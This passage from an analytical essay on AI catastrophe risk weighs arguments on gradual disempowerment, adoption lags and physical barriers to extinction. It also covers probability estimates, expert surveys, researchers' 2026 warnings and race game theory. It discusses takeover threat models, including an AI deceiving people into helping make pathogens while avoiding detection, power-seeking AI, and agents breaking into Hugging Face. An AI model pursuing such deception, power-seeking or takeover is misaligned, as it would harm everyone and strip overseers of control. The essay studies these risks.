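5. Lost influence in one area makes influence in the others harder to defend.
6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

The second premise extends the concern well beyond unemployment. A government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, and that reason weakens if its revenue comes from AI companies instead. Workers who can halt an economy by striking have leverage that doesn't depend on elections, but they lose it once machines can do the work without them. Citizens might still vote and consumers might still choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these explicit controls to weaken as well.

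Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough precedent. Several have autocratic governments that rely little on taxing their citizens. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Revenue that doesn't come from citizens' work seems to make it easier for a government to ignore them, without forcing it to.

Technology has usually made people better off in the end, which is one objection to this argument. But in those cases machines replaced people in some tasks and made them more valuable in others. Past automation is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI outcompeted people nearly everywhere, as the first premise assumes. It is better evidence against the premise itself, since earlier predictions that machines would make human labour unnecessary have failed.

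People might also notice what is happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a company which profits from replacing staff can spend part of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which helps it replace more staff. This makes resistance harder, but governments have overcome such pressure before, for example when they outlawed child labour even though employers profited from it.

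The sixth premise is the hardest to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet have to keep the system running because it has no workable alternative. That would be a serious loss of control in practice, but not necessarily a permanent one, because the organisation could retrain people and build a fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

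None of the six premises includes a timescale. A government might become dependent on the systems within a few years if competition is fierce and the systems are reliable, but the process could take generations if each ministry, bank and court decides separately. People probably would not recognise the decisive moment when it happened, so historians might later date it decades apart.

### Decades, with time to adapt

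Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that capability turns quickly into power over the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but spread at the pace of human institutions. Their case for a long lag has these steps:

1. Invention, application and adoption are separate stages. Researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, and organisations change how they work in order to use them.
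2. The later stages move at the speed at which people can test, retrain, reorganise and regulate.
3. Adoption is slowest where mistakes cost lives or a lot of money.
4. AI therefore gains influence over the physical world gradually, and many failures come to light while people can still correct them.
5. Institutions use the time to adapt.

Electric motors illustrate the second step. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which took around 40 years. Better motors alone would not have sped up that redesign much.

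Even some fast forecasts distinguish between when AI could do a job and when it actually does it. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that "can" means only that the AI is clever enough. It still couldn't do a plumber's work until someone connected it to a robot body. Davidson's estimate is therefore compatible with adoption taking decades. HotNews.ro reports that Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change.

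But harm may not depend on how quickly most organisations adopt AI. Hospitals and banks can take 20 years to adopt a system, but a terrorist group needs to use it only once, and an AI company uses its own models before anyone else does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need the economy to reorganise first. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, and that society should strengthen its defences at many points so that no single failure is fatal. This helps if defenders act in time, but slow adoption by hospitals does nothing to ensure that they will.

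*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with several members of the *AI 2027* team, later narrowed the dispute. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon strong AGI will arrive. Someone who accepts the November forecasts of SAR in 2027 can't simply add several decades for normal adoption, because the argument for those decades partly assumes that such systems won't appear soon.

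Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment. Both accounts describe organisations handing over work one decision at a time, and they differ only on the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use the extra time to keep control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put anyone who tries at a disadvantage.

### The physical steps to extinction

The view that harm would come quickly is hardest to defend for extinction. In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means. They could not rule extinction out, but found it would be immensely difficult to bring about. An AI would need to have extinction as its aim, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection,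 and keep operating without humans to maintain it.

In an exchange on Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project argued that the need for physical production would not necessarily stop an AI. People already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, he said, and a much cleverer system might trick someone into making a pathogen. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of *The Problem*, suggested that an automated laboratory could make that person unnecessary. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that many steps have to go right in the right order to turn a design into a working product, and that if this were easy, drug development would be too. He also said that chemical weapons are rare, even though information about them is public, because of laws and supply chain controls.

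Xing's evidence about today's attackers is good. It shows that production requires skill, repeated attempts and access to materials, which take time and create chances of detection. It can't show how much of this difficulty would remain for a system better than any human scientist, since nobody has observed one. But even such a system would have to wait for the results of its experiments.

Nuclear weapons already exist, so producing them is less of an obstacle. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that nuclear facilities are separated from the public internet and built to much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software. These protections don't keep out insiders who are deceived or willing to help. Even a full nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone, according to RAND's researchers.

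Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of 8.3 billion people would leave 830,000 alive. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite research concluding that a collapse from which survivors never recover is possible but extremely improbable. To hunt down the survivors, an AI would need power stations, spare parts and repairs for months or years, after killing most of the people who supply them.

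Soares argues that AI systems could cause human extinction without intending to. If they benefit from running more computers and don't care about people, he says, they could transform the world until humans can't live in it, even in remote places. If he is right, RAND's first condition, intent, isn't necessary, but the physical task is larger because the AI needs an industry big enough to change the planet.

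Suppose, for illustration, that machine-run industry had to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one doubling every three months. Soares worries about robots that build factories which build more robots. Such a chain could in principle double quickly, but none exists today. Scripps News notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling the humanoid robot Optimus, let alone for having the robots build each other.

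People would also respond. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, switching off a dangerous system works if people recognise the danger in time, can reach all the relevant components, and don't cause a greater hazard by stopping them. A slow disaster gives people more time to do this. But defences that look separate may fail together because they depend on the same communications network or power supply. Governments whose communications are down may also be unable to send engineers and equipment where they are needed, even if they have plenty of both.

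Soares doesn't think a list of barriers settles the matter, because he fears an AI that could start from almost nothing and invent better technology than any weapon it might steal. Xing calls such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence handwaving, and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone bases laws on them. Xing is right that the claim "it would find a way" can't be tested and gives no date. But being unable to predict the method is weak reassurance, since a beginner can't predict how a chess champion will win either. The chess comparison doesn't help estimate how long harm would take, because a champion starts with the pieces, while an AI would have to build the technology it invents.

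These barriers make extinction within months of superintelligence look very unlikely, and extinction within two or three years would require extraordinarily fast industrial growth. They are much weaker evidence about disempowerment, because a system that controlled the weapons, the networks and the loyalty of enough officials could take over while leaving factories and their workers in place. After that, nobody could interrupt the remaining steps to extinction, even if they took 50 years. People who want to prevent extinction may therefore have only until the takeover to act.

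### What would favour each account

Evidence for the fast account would have to come from the physical world. The first signs might be AI-designed machines that work after a few trials, laboratories that run for months without staff, or robot production that needs fewer hours of human labor with each doubling of output. An intelligence explosion alone would support only the account's first premise. If superintelligent systems existed for several years and still depended on people for repairs and materials, the prediction of a short lag before extinction would look wrong, though people might by then have lost control in other ways.

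A persistent gap between AI's performance on tests and in ordinary work would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds such a gap in data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail and where METR found the strongest acceleration. His result is also better evidence about when the capabilities will arrive than about how long harm would take afterwards, because it suggests that AI is less capable at real work than its scores imply. There would be direct evidence of a long lag if hospitals, armies and power companies took decades to adopt even highly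 reliable systems, and if safety rules survived pressure from competitors.

The key question for gradual disempowerment is whether people can still take decisions back from AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would gain support if governments that drew more of their revenue from AI companies became less responsive to voters, or if firms that kept people in charge steadily lost market share. Evidence against it would include courts, regulators and company boards regularly withdrawing powers from AI systems and managing well without them. A government could test this by switching off the AI systems in one agency for a week and seeing whether the staff can still do the work.

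## From arrival dates to the chance of catastrophe by a given year

The chance of a catastrophe by a given year depends on when the relevant capability arrives, how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe, and how long after its arrival that would happen. Many public warnings leave out at least one of these estimates, so a figure like "10% chance of doom" can be read in many different ways.

### The calculation

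Choose one outcome, such as human extinction, and one capability that would make it possible, such as superintelligence. Let a(t) be the probability that the capability arrives in year t, and q(t) the probability that an arrival in that year sooner or later leads to the outcome. L(T − t) is the share of those catastrophes that have happened by year T, when T − t years have passed. Multiply the three for each arrival year, then add up the products for all years up to T:

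Dated risk by T = Σ a(t) × q(t) × L(T − t)

The figures in this example are invented. With the short lag, 80% of the catastrophes that follow a 2027 arrival happen by the end of 2030, as do 40% of those that follow an arrival in 2028–30. With the long lag, the shares are 30% and 10%.

| Arrival | Chance of arrival (a) | Chance that it leads to the outcome (q) | Risk at any date | Risk by end of 2030, short lag | Risk by end of 2030, long lag |
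| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 30% | 20% | 6% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 2028–30 | 35% | 15% | 5.25% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 2031–40 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| After 2040 | 15% | 5% | 0.75% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 14% | about 7% | about 2% |

Two forecasters can agree on every arrival date and on a total risk of 14%, yet one can put the risk by 2030 at 7% and the other at 2% because they disagree about the lag between arrival and catastrophe. Anyone who hears only the 2030 figures may wrongly think they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

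A slowdown can reduce the risk by a given year more than it reduces the total risk. Suppose it moves 20 of the 30 percentage points of arrival probability for 2027 into 2031–40. With the short lag, the risk by the end of 2030 falls from 6.9% to 3.7%, but the total falls only from 14% to 12%. The total falls at all only because later arrivals are assumed to be less dangerous, since people have had more time to prepare. If q were 20% in every year, the total would be 20% with or without the slowdown, which would only delay any catastrophe.

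The formula covers only one capability and one outcome, so a pandemic that terrorists start with the help of a weaker model needs a separate term. Forecasters who combine extinction, disempowerment and mass death into a single q can't tell afterwards which of them their number describes.

### Why the 10% date can matter more than the median

Forecasters usually quote a median, the year by which they think arrival has a 50% chance. For some decisions, the year by which it has a 10% chance is more useful. Suppose that in late 2026 a forecaster's 10% date is 2030 and the median is 2038, and that a protective measure takes four years to build. A government that plans for the median could wait until 2034 to start, but there would then be a 50% chance of arrival by the time the measure was ready. If q, the chance of extinction given arrival, is 20%, waiting leaves a 10% chance of extinction that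 the measure would come too late to prevent, compared with 2% if the government starts at once. For a population of 8.3 billion, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 830 million lives, which far outweighs what most measures could cost.

Early arrivals may also be more dangerous, since people have had less time to prepare. In the table, 2027 accounts for 30% of arrivals but 43% of the total risk.

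This reasoning works for irreversible harms and for defences that take years to build, but less well for private decisions. The Irish Times asked in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) whether it still makes sense to invest in a pension. Someone who stops saving because of a 10% risk will be poorer in the other 90% of cases. A 10% date is also harder to estimate than a median, because it depends on combinations of events that the forecaster considers unlikely. Forecasters can get these early dates badly wrong. For example, the AI Futures Project gave a research speed-up less than a 4% chance, and less than three months later it had come to believe in the speed-up.

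### Carlsmith's six premises

It is hard to guess q in one go, so some writers split it up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which he estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people and the world would let them do (65%).
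2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
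6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. In the formula, the first premise corresponds to arrival and the other five to q. The lag is implicit in the 2070 deadline.

The chain shows where two people disagree. Someone who thinks safe systems will be nearly as easy to build as unsafe ones rejects the third premise and doesn't need to assess the rest. But modest differences on each premise multiply into a large difference in the final probability. Six premises at 50% each give 1.6%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%.

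Critics object that such guesses aren't independent, so multiplying them gives too low a number. Carlsmith's method doesn't need independence, since each probability already takes the earlier premises as given, but people find it hard to do this in their heads. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is generally hard to control, and that the third, fourth and fifth premises are each 90% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Looked at separately, each premise has a probability of 50%, and multiplying them gives 12.5%. But the three tend to be true together, so the correct probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%. The third premise is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so someone who grants it should raise the fourth to 82% and, after granting the fourth as well, raise the fifth to 89%.

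Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and adds that almost any event can be made to look improbable by describing it as a long series of steps. The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out a lasting seizure of power by a few people who control obedient AI, and a pandemic that people start with AI's help. On the other hand, a story with many vivid steps can make each one seem more likely than it is. The correlation between the premises means that a forecaster has to check each number against the ones before it, but it doesn't prove that 5% was too low.

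### What surveys have found

Survey researchers ask people to estimate q directly instead of building it up step by step. Both the questions and the results vary a great deal.

The most informative recent forecast comes from a panel of AI experts, *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers they gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then.

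| Respondents and date | Outcome | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people, if progress is rapid | Median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| The same experts | The same catastrophe, if progress is slow | Median 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
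| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI experts, tournament of 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament of 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Because the rapid scenario assumes that very capable AI arrives by 2030, the experts' answers for it mostly reflect q and the lag. If the risk is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, they place about a tenth of it in the first few years and half of it after 2050. This comparison is rough because dividing one median by another doesn't give any respondent's view. Still, the experts seem to expect a long lag even when told to assume fast progress.

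The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

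The safety leaders gave much higher numbers, but they were answering a different question. It covered permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and didn't mention AI. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people chose 70% or more, which is why the mean is so far above the median. People who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected arrival dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement within this group must be about what happens after AGI arrives.

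AI Impacts obtained the same median of 5% in 2022 and 2023. In both years it also asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, but the more likely explanation for the higher median is that the words "inability to control" brought a particular story to mind. We can therefore learn very little from a difference between 5% and 10% in any such survey.

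The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the 2022 tournament, which tested whether discussion would resolve the disagreement. Over several months, 169 participants exchanged arguments in teams and earned rewards for persuasive ones. At the end, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI still differed by nearly a factor of ten. Even excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, individual answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

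The tournament also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100. The AI experts' median was 12%, compared with 10% for the rapid scenario in 2026. The two expert groups differed, but it is surprising that the later estimate wasn't higher after four years of faster progress than most forecasters expected.

### Who ends up in the sample

The safety leaders chose their careers partly because they worry about such outcomes, which can raise the field's estimates even if working in it changes nobody's mind. Suppose three quarters of knowledgeable people put the risk at 2% and one quarter put it at 30%. The average is 9% and the median 2%. If the worried people are five times as likely to go into AI safety, they make up 62.5% of that field, where the average is 19.5% and the median 30%.

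This doesn't show that the worried people are wrong. Someone who studies the arguments closely and finds them convincing may well start working on the problem, so sampling the people who know the arguments best also means sampling people who accept them. Conversely, researchers who find the whole subject silly learn less about it and are less likely to fill in a questionnaire.

AI Impacts avoided part of the problem by inviting published AI researchers regardless of their opinions and saying little about the topic in advance. But only around 15% of them responded in 2023. Skill at building AI systems also doesn't make someone good at predicting wars, laws or the behaviour of future machines. Superforecasters have shown that they can predict political and economic events a year or so ahead, but their record on AI is worse. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold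 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

The selection is much stronger among the individuals who make the news. Tens of millions of people read about a researcher who resigns and warns of extinction, but none read about a colleague who thinks the risk is 0.1% and stays at work. People may also speak out for reasons other than concern. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports the computer scientist Wendy Hall as saying that some of the messaging could be marketing, as both OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to list their shares. The same article quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as saying that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. If he is right, ignorance of the technology doesn't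 explain the worry. But senior employees have also spent longer among worried colleagues, and they usually own more stock.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon gave no probability when he resigned on 8 September. His line that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" is a claim about what its developers believe, and "could" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* also reports his later interviews. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He therefore gave a date for loss of control and another for extinction up to three years later, but neither a(t) nor q.

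The next day, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade", which means by September 2036. International Business Times Australia reports that in a follow-up he rated the risk from current models as low and said he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Within days, two newspapers had given an earlier deadline. The Los Angeles Times wrote "within the next decade" in its article but "this decade" in the summary above it, and The Irish Times had 2030 in its headline. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030, and it should be lower still if superintelligence has to come first.

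Headlines have omitted the conditions attached to other statements. Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, published a letter to his family on 26 November. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter, which compares the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" to a coin toss, but only "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". Deccan Chronicle's headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), kept the number and the year but omitted the condition. Without that condition, his estimate would presumably be lower, since a slowdown may happen. His figure also includes disempowerment that leaves everyone alive, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that people will die. He gave a 5 to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays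 at the end of 2027, in part because AI may have taken over.

Paul Christiano became more specific over the autumn. When he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, he saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration in AI leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He added that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* quotes him as writing that "most people could die" if that happens.

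In a podcast published on 16 November, Christiano said that an AI takeover looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and that the risk is significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also sees maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. In his lectures that month, he called an eventual takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, though he hoped the real probability was much lower.

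If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and takeover within that year has a chance above 10% on the same path, then at least three in ten arrivals must lead to a takeover within months (assuming that takeover requires superintelligence). That is compatible with his view, which thezvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, that people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. A reader who accepts the one in three chance but expects takeover to require years of factory building should put the chance of takeover within the next year much lower.

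Daniel Kokotajlo's best-known estimate is a probability of around 70%, with no deadline, that the current course ends in catastrophes such as human extinction. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish-language article published by Sözcü in October, quotes the figure, and the blogger gcoleman86 traces it to a July podcast in *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction*. In November Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. These are estimates of when AI more competent than any human expert will arrive, so Kokotajlo's November figure is not an update to his 70%. They also don't settle the chance of extinction, which two people who agree with Kokotajlo about the explosion could put at 70% and 1%.

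Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated on 23 October that AI has a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) quotes his qualification: "It depends on what we do next." Dario Amodei declined to give a number for a similar reason. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports his view that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He thinks the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and governments choose well, but could be even higher than Hubinger's 10% if they choose badly. His objection is reasonable, though it is also convenient for him, since he makes some of those choices. It doesn't rule out a forecast, because people can assign probabilities to choices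 too.

Geoffrey Hinton, who called such figures a wild guess in September, had told the BBC in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years. The two statements are consistent, since he could give an estimate while regarding it as a wild guess.

### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks such claims don't meet the standards of science. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 does have this problem. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if humanity is alive in 2037, the forecaster can reply that the forecast gave survival a 90% chance. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two theories, one that puts the risk for the decade at 10% and another that puts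 it at 0.1%. After a decade without extinction, the probability of the first theory has fallen only from 50% to 47%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in a 2024 essay on why governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from millions of similar houses, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction by AI has no set of similar cases, and nobody has a comparable theory of how societies and advanced AI interact. Estimates of it therefore rest on personal judgement, whose quality can't be checked for rare events because even forecasters with excellent records on ordinary questions have made too few forecasts about disasters. Christiano concedes much of this and calls any probability of takeover an expression of subjective opinion.

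The evidence could be missing for a reason unrelated to the size of the risk. In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024), Vojtěch Kovařík, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson asked what a formal model would need to contain to test the arguments for the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Each requirement makes the model considerably more complicated, and a model that met them all might be too complex to analyse. A model simple enough to analyse may leave out the features that make the real world dangerous. They took no position on whether the claim is true, but their result is a problem both for people who are reassured by the lack of proof and for people who are sure of doom.

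Forecasters reply that governments have to make decisions before there is a science of extinction. A government that allows a training run because nobody has proved it dangerous is acting as if the risk were low enough, even if it never writes down a number. Writing one down lets others compare the risk with the benefits and notice inconsistencies. Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, has defended probabilities without a statistical basis on similar grounds, as a more precise way of saying "unlikely" or "quite possible". This is a good argument for stating uncertainty in numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate. Someone who hears "10%" from an expert may give it the same weight as a doctor's figure for the risk of an operation, which is based on thousands of patients.

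Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* proposes dropping the overall probability and studying the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind them. Its authors disclaim any special knowledge of AI and have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment. They complain that the debate focuses far too much on extinction. They note that RAND considered extinction by nuclear war unlikely because there are too few usable warheads, yet such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Forecasters can accept most of this, since they have to name an outcome and a route to use the formula. But a regulator who has studied ten routes still has to decide which deserves the most money, and that requires at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

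Parts of the calculation can be tested before any catastrophe, by checking arrival forecasts for the next few years and forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts and the superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15% by that year for the experts. A few such events in the next five years would be a reason to put less trust in the lower estimates of AI risk, though a power failure that kills 50 people would still be poor evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

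## When racing pays: the game theory of competing developers

An AI company may want the whole industry to slow down but fear that a rival would use a pause to get ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that fear makes racing the better choice. That depends on a few numbers, most importantly the risk of disaster, and the companies disagree about them.

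### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies could each build superintelligence. Each can either race or hold back by going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Payoffs range from 0 for a disaster that destroys both to 1 for winning alone.

- If both hold back, there is no disaster and they share the prize, so each gets 1/2.
- If only one races, it wins 1 unless a disaster happens, which has probability d. It can expect 1 − d. The company left behind gets b if there is no disaster, so it can expect b(1 − d).
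- If both race, they finish together and share the prize unless a disaster happens, which has probability D. Each can expect (1 − D)/2. D is presumably higher than d, because two racers both have a reason to cut corners.

When b = 0, a rival's victory is as bad for a company as a disaster. If the rival holds back, racing yields 1 − d and holding back yields 1/2, so racing is better if d is below 50%. If the rival races, holding back yields nothing, so racing is better unless disaster is certain.

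If d is below 50%, each company therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. When d is above 50%, each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race otherwise. This is a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, both companies holding back or both racing, in which neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

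If b is high enough, yielding is the best reply to a racer. With d = 20% and D = 40%, racing against a racer has a payoff of 0.3 and yielding has one of 0.8 × b, so yielding is better once b exceeds 0.375.

| d | D | b | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 0 | Race (0.8 against 0.5) | Race (0.3 against 0) | Prisoner's dilemma |
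| 60% | 80% | 0 | Hold back (0.5 against 0.4) | Race (0.1 against 0) | Trust dilemma |
| 20% | 40% | 0.5 | Race (0.8 against 0.5) | Hold back (0.4 against 0.3) | Chicken: each wants to be the only racer |
| 60% | 80% | 0.5 | Hold back (0.5 against 0.4) | Hold back (0.2 against 0.1) | No dilemma |

Nobody knows the true values of d, D or b, so the game each company is playing depends on what it believes about the risk and about a rival's victory. These beliefs can differ. Suppose both companies set b at 0, but one thinks d is 20% and the other thinks it is 60%. The more optimistic company will race whatever the other does. The worried company knows this and does better by racing too. One confident developer can therefore start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

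A trust dilemma doesn't guarantee restraint either. With d = 60% and D = 80%, a company does better by holding back only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will do the same. With d = 90% and D = 95%, it needs to be only 6% sure.

### The dispute over the 50% line

The 50% line between the two dilemmas comes from the choice of payoffs. The payoff for mutual restraint is halfway between those for victory and disaster. This assumes that, compared with mutual restraint, a company gains as much by winning as it loses in a disaster, which few people would accept if the disaster meant their own extinction.

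Hunter Ash gave a similar figure on social media in 2026. He argued that nuclear deterrence is no model for AI because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. If the people who fear AI are right, he said, building AGI is the same as firing it, and a side that held back could not retaliate after losing. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, since a few months' lead might become permanent.

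A LessWrong post of 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes both men and answers with a more general version of the game. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both sides get 0. A winner who keeps control gains W, and the loser loses L. If the winner loses control, which has probability p, both sides lose K. A lone builder can then expect (1 − p)W − pK, so holding back is the better reply to restraint if

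p > W / (W + K)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post calls nine times a fairly conservative assumption, since doom would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. It also notes that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more (Amodei now declines to give a number). By their own estimates, they may well be in a trust dilemma.

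L doesn't appear in the formula, so the fear of losing can't turn this trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much trust the players need. With W = 1, K = 9 and p = 20%, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back once it is 44% sure that the other will. If losing is as bad as doom, it needs to be 80% sure. Aschenbrenner's worry therefore still matters, but as a worry about verification, which the post calls the hard part.

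In one of several objections, a reader argued that the benefit of winning could exceed the harm of doom, because the winner might shape the whole future and a superintelligence might save individual leaders from dying of old age. If winning were three times as good as disaster is bad, the threshold would rise to 75%. The post's author replied that government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, although the heads of AI companies might. The reader expected leaders to start thinking about it around the time they started taking extinction seriously.

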